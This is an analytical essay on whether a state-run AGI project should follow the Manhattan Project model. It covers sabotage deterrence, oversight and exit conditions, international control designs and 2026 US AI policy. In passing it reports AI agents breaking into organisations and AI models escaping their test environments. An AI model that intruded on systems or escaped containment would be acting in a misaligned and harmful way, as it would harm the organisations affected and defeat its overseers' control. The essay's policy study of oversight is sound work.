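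Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks on such a project. Spies would first learn what it was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training data or model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten other targets. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and insiders. Since every government would know this, Hendrycks and colleagues expect few to attempt such a project. They want the United States to compete in AI by other means, such as making more chips at home.

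Their argument is a serious problem for a project meant to dominate the world, but it is less clear that mutual sabotage would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. Countries can watch a missile silo from space, but a crucial improvement in an algorithm might involve a few researchers and no new buildings. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence analysts identify 90% of these but wrongly flag 10% of ordinary projects. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless.

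Nobody has agreed what should trigger an attack, either. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, with no obvious point at which this becomes intolerable. A government may be too late if it waits for certainty, but acting early would mean attacking something its rival regards as normal business. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to set out the steps of escalation in advance and to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services, if possible through inspections. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

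*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns that better surveillance and security could make a project almost immune to hackers and covert sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, which could start a much larger war. Security that protects a project from theft would therefore also make the world more dangerous in this respect.

History gives limited support to the idea that powerful states sabotage each other by default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, and North Korea built its bombs anyway. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, when it alone had atomic weapons. It considered striking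 China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to. Leaders may feel differently about a technology that threatens their survival more directly, but these cases suggest that they often accept a dangerous rival rather than risk a war.

### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to Reuters. The next exchange is due by November.

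Neither measure limits what either country can build or lets one inspect the other, so the two do little to create the trust that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as they broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick, credible explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation.

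The two countries use different names for the dialogue, so its subject is not entirely clear. Talks about AI in general could easily concentrate on trade, chips and consumer safety, while the United States would presumably want to discuss much more capable systems. Both governments also have an incentive to keep talking while they develop AI.

The Cold War gives a rough idea of how long the next steps might take. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972. By then each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos. The United States and China would need some comparable way to check each other's AI development before either could safely rely on the other's restraint.

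## Who controls the programme, and who can stop it

A government can promise a rival restraint only if someone at home can stop its programme, and that person may not be the one who runs it. A programme's owner has legal title to its plants, patents or AI models, while its commander decides what the staff work on. Overseers can inspect the work and demand explanations, and whoever can withdraw the money or the legal permission can end it. Arguments about a state AGI project tend to focus on ownership, even though the American public owned the Manhattan Project and had no say in it.

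### Control of the Manhattan Project

The US government owned the atomic bomb factories and hired companies to run them. DuPont built and operated Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. General Groves commanded the programme under a small committee of officers and scientists. President Roosevelt reserved larger policy questions for himself and five others, including his vice-president, Henry Wallace. Harry Truman did not inherit Wallace's share in oversight when he replaced him in January 1945, and nobody briefed him on the programme.

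Congress normally controls a programme through its budget. Vannevar Bush, who led the government's war research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that having to defend the atomic bomb project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Roosevelt paid for the early work from special funds he could spend as he chose. Bush guessed the bomb would cost $400 million, but the bill grew to five times that without any open debate.

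Some members of Congress did ask questions. Truman, then a senator leading a committee that looked for waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 to leave Hanford alone at the request of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter in the House but backed down. A few congressional leaders were eventually told the secret, mainly so that they could get the money approved and keep their colleagues quiet.

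Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. He could legally have ended the project, but most of his advisers on it were already involved in it. On 25 July the Army sent its air commander an order, drafted by Groves, to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as they became ready. Attacks would therefore continue unless the president stopped them, and the Nagasaki attack needed no new decision from him. On 10 August, the day after that attack, Truman forbade any more atomic attacks without his express permission.

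### Why the work outlived its reason

Groves also controlled much of the intelligence that could have ended the project. The Alsos mission, a unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research, answered largely to him. In November 1944 its scientists read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the following month. By his account, Groves had said at a dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his resignation did not start a debate.

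In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its peace terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves's office held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. Another group in Chicago had proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Wellerstein writes that those in power never took the Chicago proposals seriously.

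He describes the change of target from Germany to Japan as mission creep, in which a deterrent gradually became a weapon that everyone assumed the United States would use. The change may have begun earlier than he suggests. In May 1943 the committee overseeing Groves was already discussing the Japanese fleet as a target, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Many scientists were working for a purpose that their leaders had never treated as the only one.

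The money already spent gave the officials responsible a further reason to continue, because a successful bomb was their best defence against a congressional investigation. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no certainty of a bomb, and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. He suggested that outside scientists review the project.

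It can make sense to finish a programme that would not be worth starting. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion and its product is worth $3 billion. After the government has spent $1.8 billion, circumstances change and the product is worth only $500 million. The programme would no longer be worth starting, but completing it costs only $200 million and so still gains $300 million. The remaining cost falls every month, which makes a purely financial test easier to pass. With a hazardous technology, the calculation also has to include the harm the finished product could do. If that harm were valued at more than $300 million in this example, the government should stop.

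Jobs help protect a programme politically, particularly if contractors spread the work over many states. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Support in other states had weakened once the government chose a site in Texas. The estimated cost had also more than doubled, and in this case Congress could see the figures and vote on them.

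The agencies that run a programme may also want to keep it going, but they do not always succeed. NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970, after Congress and the White House had cut its budget. Even the bomb programme languished after the war. Wellerstein blames this partly on how little anyone had thought about what would follow, because secrecy had confined such questions to fewer than a dozen people.

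### What an exit condition would contain

A government could decide at the start what would make it stop the programme. The following table sketches such an exit condition for the bomb and for a state AGI project, in the author's own wording.

| Part of the condition | Manhattan Project, 1942 | State AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deter a German atomic bomb | Build AGI before a less careful rival does |
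| Evidence for stopping | Good intelligence that Germany has no bomb programme, or its surrender | Inspections showing that the rival has stopped, or repeated failure to show that the next step is safe |
| Judge | Officials with access to intelligence who do not answer to Groves | A body with its own technical staff and access to intelligence |
| Default | Funding ends after three months | Permission to train larger models expires |
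| Change of purpose | The president and congressional leaders approve it in writing | Congress votes on it |
| Closure | A plan for the factories, uranium and designs | A plan for the chips, model weights and any copies |
| Staff | Help in returning to universities and companies | The same, with limits on taking secrets abroad |

Whether the programme's permission expires by default probably matters most. If it does, the programme's supporters have to make their case again. Otherwise, its critics have to win a vote against an organisation that already has money, staff and allies in Congress.

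Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review. Congress put them in parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and repeatedly renewed those powers. In 2015 it used an expiry date to end the government's bulk collection of telephone records, but it did so with information that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked in 2013. A secret AGI project would need overseers who could obtain such information without a leak.

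An exit condition would probably not have ended the Manhattan Project in 1944, because the war with Japan continued and Roosevelt could have approved that war as the project's new purpose. But he would have had to make that choice openly among a wider group, which might have discussed how to use the bomb before the work was nearly complete.

A rival that learned the condition for stopping the programme might also fake evidence that it had been met. The government could keep the details of the condition secret from the public, as long as some people outside the programme knew them and could act on them.

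### The concentration-of-power objection

An exit condition works only while someone can make the people running a programme obey it. Critics fear that AGI could let those people ignore it. They argue that advanced AI can replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed, that a single project removes rival centres of power, and that secrecy hides abuse.

Past coup attempts suggest that rulers need cooperation. In March 1920 right-wing officers seized the government quarter in Berlin, but civil servants refused to work for them, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during another failed coup. Bostrom (2025) warns in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work.

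A rough model by the author shows why the number of helpers matters. If a plot needs k people, each with an independent chance r of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each person involved independently has a 5% chance (r) of exposing a plot, one that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of escaping exposure. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 60%. In reality, people's decisions aren't independent, because they influence one another, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces a lower risk of refusal.

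Current AI systems can't replace an army or a civil service, so this premise concerns future ones. Developers might train those systems to refuse illegal orders, as a good officer would. That would help only if the person giving the orders couldn't also have the systems retrained.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging the AI companies would be wise, mainly because of the premise about rival centres. If several companies have advanced AI, a court or newspaper that distrusts one can use another's system to investigate. Foreign projects would limit what a state could do abroad but offer its own citizens much less protection.

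The best counterexample to the concern that state control of AGI would lead to dictatorship is nuclear weapons, because the American government has controlled the country's entire arsenal since 1945 without becoming a dictatorship. But a ruler with nuclear weapons still needs people to collect taxes, read everyone's messages and arrest journalists, and AGI could do much of that work.

The Manhattan Project provides direct evidence that secrecy can hide abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for it and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. They apparently told almost none of the patients what the injections contained. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans first heard of the injections in the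 1990s.

The secret Manhattan Project returned to ordinary politics in 1946, when Congress rejected a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and instead put a civilian commission in charge. Congress could do this because the programme still depended on its funding and on scientists, many of whom had campaigned against the bill. AGI might reduce both kinds of dependence.

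Supporters of a state project reply that private power is no better checked. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. A company that automated its own research could keep its best model private and use it to influence elections or officials, and citizens would have no right to dismiss its management.

This is a good reason not to leave AI companies alone, but it doesn't show that merging them would help. A company that breaks the law still faces prosecutors, police and courts that it doesn't control. A state project would give the most capable AI to the only organisation allowed to use force. Whoever owns the system, the people who command it should not choose their overseers or be able to overrule an order to stop.

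### Designs that share control

One way to divide these powers is to give some to other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. Bostrom would open private AGI companies to investors around the world. Others want to copy CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The table compares these with proposals from the 1940s for controlling atomic energy. The last two columns are the author's judgements.

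| Design | Who owns the technology | Who decides | Who may leave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's proposal, 1944 | The United States and Britain at first | The Allied governments, by negotiation | Any government | Relies on Stalin responding well |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | An international authority | The authority | A state that seizes local plants, which would alarm the others | Requires a closed society to admit foreigners |
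| Baruch plan, 1946 | An international authority, but the United States keeps its bombs at first | The authority, with no veto over punishment | No state, without risking punishment | Asks the Soviet Union to give up its programme first |
| CERN-style project | Member states | A council with one vote for each state | Any member, after giving notice | Slow, and too open for hazardous work |
| Intelsat-style project | Members that invest | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Any member | The largest investor dominates |
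| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Its members, led by the United States | Allies, though they might lose access to chips | Leaves rivals outside until late |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders in many countries | Company boards, within government rules | Any shareholder, by selling | Gives powerful people a reason to oppose a halt |

### Early plans for controlling the atom

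Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised Los Alamos after escaping from Nazi-occupied Denmark, wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, without giving away the design. He thought the Allies could agree on control more easily while they were still fighting together. Churchill rebuffed him in May 1944. Roosevelt seemed friendlier in August, but the next month he and Churchill rejected the idea and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr was not leaking secrets.

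Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so Bohr's disclosure would have given away less than Churchill feared and might not have earned as much trust as Bohr hoped.

The first detailed American plan came in March 1946, from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The advisers thought inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear plants, because a country could use the same plant for electricity or bombs. They proposed an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer uses to individual countries. With the plants spread across the world, a government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant openly, and other governments would have time to respond.

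Uranium would have become harder to control over time. Ord notes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control permanently.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on control afterwards, so each government was asking the other to take the greater risk. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained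 and the plan went no further.

Later arrangements were more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries continue to own. Members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Three months might be enough time to respond to a country that still has to build bombs, but a country that left an AI project with a copy of the model could use it at once.

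### Designs for AI

The CERN model suits a project with little military value. CERN's founding agreement bars military work and requires it to publish its results, so no member has much reason to fear the others. Publishing an AGI design would give it to everyone, including governments that had never joined. CERN is also slow. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008.

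Intelsat moved faster because its largest investor had a bigger say. Comsat, an American company set up by Congress, began with about 61% of the votes in 1964 and managed the network, which had its first satellite working the following year. Other countries accepted this partly because they got access to a technology that few could build alone, and the American share declined as they invested more. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network in 1971. In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explored an AI project modelled on Intelsat. Such a project might attract American allies, but the Soviet response suggests that China would be much harder to recruit.

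Belfield's partnership would carry out the largest training runs at shared, heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state.

Access to chips is the main reward for joining the system Belfield describes. An international agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check how each country regulated advanced AI, and a country that failed could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By contrast, each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear exports has between six and 59 makers. This gives chip suppliers more influence than the owners of uranium had in 1946, at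 least until China can make comparable chips.

Belfield also expected that by 2030 the largest training runs would require hundreds of billions of dollars in total. That would exclude all but the richest companies and states, and encourage developers to share the cost. But the richest companies are already investing on that scale alone, so they have little financial reason to join. He thinks the full system could take years or decades to build. It also relies on progress continuing to require huge amounts of computing power, because a method that needed less would be much harder to supervise.

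Bostrom would rely on property law instead of a new international body. In one version, a single public company would develop AGI, with American support and investors from around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government would set safety rules and could halt the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. Placing data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break, because other governments could seize the ones on their territory.

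Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans, about 4.2% of humanity, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that world share ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

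Sharing profits widely does not necessarily mean sharing control. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, shares that carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If 90% of shares carried one vote, 9% carried ten and 1% carried 1,000, the holders of that last 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes, like profits, to be widely distributed, but founders rarely give up control voluntarily.

His plan could also make a company harder to stop. He wants wealthy and powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. They would have the same reason to oppose a long safety halt, which might cost them nearly as much. Investors in many countries could then defend a dangerous project politically, as people defend a weapons programme that provides jobs.

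### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Bostrom considers the existing industry a rough version of his model, and American policy in 2026 left that industry largely unchanged. Private companies own and run the leading AI projects, and federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In June, President Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if their developers agree (Newsday, 2026).

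Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline, but the White House would not say whether the document would be made public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release in September, arguing that Congress needed the framework to write good laws and that the public had to be able to oversee the government's reviews. A security need to hide details of particular tests would not explain withholding the rules for conducting them.

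On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers of protection each company would have: internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both the team and the auditor. The accord's one-page text leaves open whether any of this should become law "over time". Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, immediately raised the question of enforcement.

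The companies have since agreed on dates. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House said they would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same day. These dates make it easier to tell whether the companies have kept their word, but come with no penalty for missing them.

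In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is present during training may notice problems that an auditor checking records later would miss. But the company invited the evaluator in and can presumably end the arrangement.

The federal Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, doesn't own or command any AI project. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted a charter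 within two weeks.

The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to write a report within 120 days, by about February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter requires the force to review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents. The force will recommend improvements "under existing authorities", so it starts without new powers. It answers to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton also has to keep America ahead in AI, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

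In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate legal cases involving AI. It has asked federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could prevent agencies from working against each other, but it also gives a few political appointees advance notice of any case against a favoured company.

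Courts, Congress and the states remain outside this arrangement. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits, that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's ideas. For now, under the accord, an auditor who finds a dangerous model would report it to a committee of the company's own board. Some state laws require companies to report serious incidents, but none of the accord's four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to halt its work.

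## What the Manhattan Project can and cannot show

Supporters of a state AGI project point to the speed of the Manhattan Project, while critics point to its secrecy and the spies it missed. Both are arguing by analogy, and one programme from the 1940s supports some of their conclusions much better than others.

### When an analogy is evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. That support can be strong or weak, but it never makes the conclusion certain.

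A historical case is evidence about a new one only if the two share the features that caused the outcome. The Manhattan Project used a great deal of electricity and so does AI, but this similarity doesn't show whether an AGI project would succeed. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton warns that similarity alone "authorizes too many inferences". The philosopher Mary Hesse gave a stricter account in 1966. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, corresponding parts must be similar, and causal relations must connect the parts within each case. Settled theory let the Manhattan Project's engineers specify factories, so one relevant question is whether AI has a theory of that kind.

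How closely another programme must resemble the Manhattan Project for a comparison to hold depends on the conclusion. One case is enough to prove that something is possible. The atomic bomb shows that a government can turn a laboratory discovery into a working weapon in under seven years, but not how often such attempts succeed.

The Manhattan Project can guide the design of another programme only if the same mechanism operates in both. A project whose specialists have to combine what they know, as they did on implosion, could copy the open discussion at Los Alamos. If the work could be divided into separate tasks, open discussion would mainly make espionage easier.

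Forecasts require more evidence than other uses of the Manhattan Project. To predict from it that an AGI project would finish in three years, a forecaster would need either evidence that AI matches the bomb in every factor that affected how long the project took, or a long record of similar programmes, but neither is available.

### How researchers use the comparison

In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes analogies that predict from analogies that supply concepts. Much of the research comparing AI with nuclear technology uses the comparison to supply concepts. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She then added more from the reference lists. The 43 works she selected cover the early years of a new technology, international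 security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that many writers who compare them don't need a close match. These writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, which can help describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and look for policies to avoid. They also cite the radical plans of the 1940s, such as international ownership of uranium, to persuade people to consider equally bold plans today.

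Hatz is right that borrowing a concept or widening a debate requires little similarity. But a warning is a forecast of failure, so it is justified only if the cause of the past failure is also present in the new case. The Baruch plan meets this condition fairly well. The Soviet Union objected to a plan that would have preserved an American lead, and China would have the same reason to object to an AI agreement that preserved one.

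Her review left out work that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so it would seldom have included a writer who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach. It is a good guide to how people use the analogy, but it doesn't test whether the lessons they draw are correct.

### The programmes that people forget

Wellerstein searched Google's digitised books for phrases such as "a Manhattan Project for" and found that they were rare during the Cold War and began to spread only after the Soviet Union fell, perhaps because fewer people then associated the name with the threat of nuclear war. He has since come across calls for a Manhattan Project for nutritional supplements. Nobody seems to invoke the failed Synthetic Fuels Corporation in this way.

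Remembering successes better than failures makes large programmes look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 30% of them succeed, and that people remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. The share of remembered programmes that succeeded is then:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

Tooze's *Against historic normalization* describes a related bias in which people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually choose stories with reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race is one of his examples, because governments managed it and the West won the Cold War.

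The next table puts the famous programmes beside others described earlier. The judgements about readiness, tests, users and scale are the author's.

| Programme | Theory ready at the start? | Clear test of success? | User assured? | At least 0.1% of GDP in peak year? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two types of bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moon landing in 1969, on time |
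| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | First test in 1949 |
| French reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | About three-quarters of electricity by 1990 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Almost | Vaccines within a year, early doses late |
| US naval reactors | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably not | *Nautilus* at sea in 1955 |
| 1976 swine flu vaccine | Yes | Yes | Only if the flu spread | No | Over 40 million vaccinated, no epidemic |
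| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yes | Yes | No | Planned, never spent | Closed in 1986, far below target |
| Efficient family car | No | Yes | No | No | Ended in 2001 without an affordable car |
| Strategic Computing | No | In part | In part | No | Useful by-products, no thinking machine |
| Fifth Generation | In part | For speed only | No | No | Met its speed target, hardly any economic effect |
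| Virus-cancer programme | In part | In part | Yes | No | Useful research, no general cancer vaccine |

Programmes with a ready theory, a clear test and an assured user delivered, while the others mostly disappointed. This pattern supports the explanations given earlier, but less strongly than it seems to, because the author filled in the table with hindsight. The conditions also tend to occur together, so the table can't show how much each one matters.

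No programme in the table spent 0.1% of GDP or more in any year on a goal whose theory was missing. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles, came fairly close. It cost about $30 billion in its first decade, or roughly 0.06% of GDP a year, and never produced the shield. The table therefore can't show whether a very large budget could make up for missing theory, which is what sceptics and supporters of an AGI project disagree about.

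Nor can it give a success rate. If n programmes all succeed, the lowest true success rate that would still produce such a record one time in 20 is p, where:

pⁿ = 5%

For the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone, p is 22%. Adding the Soviet bomb, the French reactors and Operation Warp Speed raises it only to 55%. The calculation also treats the five programmes as a random sample, which they are not.

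### What counts as success

The Manhattan Project went far over budget but did extremely well on delivery, producing a weapon in under three years. The weapon came too late for the project's original purpose, because Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

The United States gained a weapon that may have shortened the war and a monopoly that lasted four years. Wellerstein sees many reasons to believe the war would have ended fairly soon anyway, so historians mainly argue about the terms and the losses. Postwar policy rested on the mistaken beliefs that there was a single atomic "secret" to guard and that the monopoly would last. By the 1960s, Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. The United States might still have been worse off if the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, so the programme probably benefited its sponsor, though less than the events of 1945 suggest.

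The benefit to the world is much more doubtful. The two bombs killed at least 110,000 people, mostly civilians. Nuclear weapons may have prevented another war between great powers, but they also created the risk of a far worse one. Nobody can calculate the net effect without knowing what would have happened if the Americans had not built the bomb.

Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, call the programme a clear success only as "gadget production". In the Franck Report of June 1945, Chicago scientists proposed a demonstration of the bomb and warned that using it could start an arms race and make international control harder. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have as little say over how others use their work as those scientists had. That is likely in a state project, where officials would own the result, but less likely in a private company whose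 founders are also researchers.

### Was secrecy one of the causes?

Wellerstein regards secrecy as the policy that affected everything else in the Manhattan Project. He points out that a public call for a new Manhattan Project is a contradiction, since Groves would have tried to censor any public call for an atomic bomb.

Secrecy did not keep out Soviet spies, and Wellerstein attributes Germany and Japan's ignorance of the project largely to their weak intelligence work in the United States, where they missed several conspicuous leaks. Secrecy was more effective at protecting the project from scrutiny at home. He argues that a project so unlikely to succeed could not have survived a proper audit while other war work needed the same resources.

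If he is right, secrecy helped the bomb succeed by protecting it from Congress. People who want a Manhattan Project with full democratic oversight therefore want to repeat its success without one of its causes. Apollo suggests that this is sometimes possible, because Congress funded it openly at the same share of GDP. But Apollo had a public goal and a popular president behind it at the start, whereas supporters of an AGI project might have to defend a disputed forecast every year.

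### The bomb and AI

Government officials now commonly compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. According to War on the Rocks, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how officials use history, proposed that decision-makers separate what they know from what they presume, then list the likenesses and differences before acting on an analogy. Five differences between the bomb and AI matter most, and each affects different conclusions.

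In 2019, Martin and Halina stressed that the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic physics, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar makes a similar argument in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. He dates the essential theory of the bomb to about the summer of 1942 and compares a project to map the brain with the small-scale physics of the 1930s. Both accounts slightly understate how hard the bomb was to build, since plutonium surprised the bomb's designers in 1944. A technology can also advance without a full theory. Steam engines improved for more than a century before physicists could explain their efficiency, and AI models have improved without a good theory of why they work.

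The missing theory therefore weakens any promise of a delivery date more than it weakens the claim that money can buy progress. It also makes danger harder to calculate. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says that the discipline of the physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere should apply to any technology. AI developers can adopt the habit of checking, but they can't use the same method because AI has no equivalent of the equations Hans Bethe used.

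**One test and gradual progress.** After the Trinity test, everyone on the project knew that they had succeeded. AI improves in steps, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes AGI, so an AI race may have no recognisable finish. There may be no single political shock either. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on an analysis in Foreign Affairs, notes that no event like Hiroshima has made AI's dangers undeniable. It describes the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments as too remote from most people's lives to sustain public support for long-term oversight. The bomb is still a good argument for setting goals that outsiders can check, even if such goals can only be narrow for AI.

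**Scarce material and copyable software.** Inspectors can't count the copies of an AI model the way they can weigh uranium, which undermines plans to track models as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Some researchers in Hatz's review propose controlling the supply of chips instead, though they accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Controlling chips is also less effective once a developer has released a model's weights.

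**State and private origins.** In 1942 the American government started and directed the Manhattan Project and understood the science. Mint calls this the opposite of AI's history, and the difference weakens any assumption that officials could run an AGI project well or stop it easily. Tooze argues that greed and financial engineering now drive the AI race, and repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In both cases a big programme creates groups with an interest in its survival, though for AI these are shareholders and lenders rather than generals and contractors.

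Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. The American president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later help others to harm millions of people. In both cases, she argues, too much depends on one person. This is a good argument for requiring a second approval, as some other nuclear powers do for a launch, but a poor one for nationalising AI, which could give the same president both decisions.

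Unlike the atomic bomb, AI has many uses, and too many users for the government to be its only customer. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electricity grid. Private companies began the grid piecemeal, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a better guide than the bomb to how AI will spread through the economy. It is less helpful on catastrophic misuse because a stolen AI model, unlike a grid, can be copied and run elsewhere.

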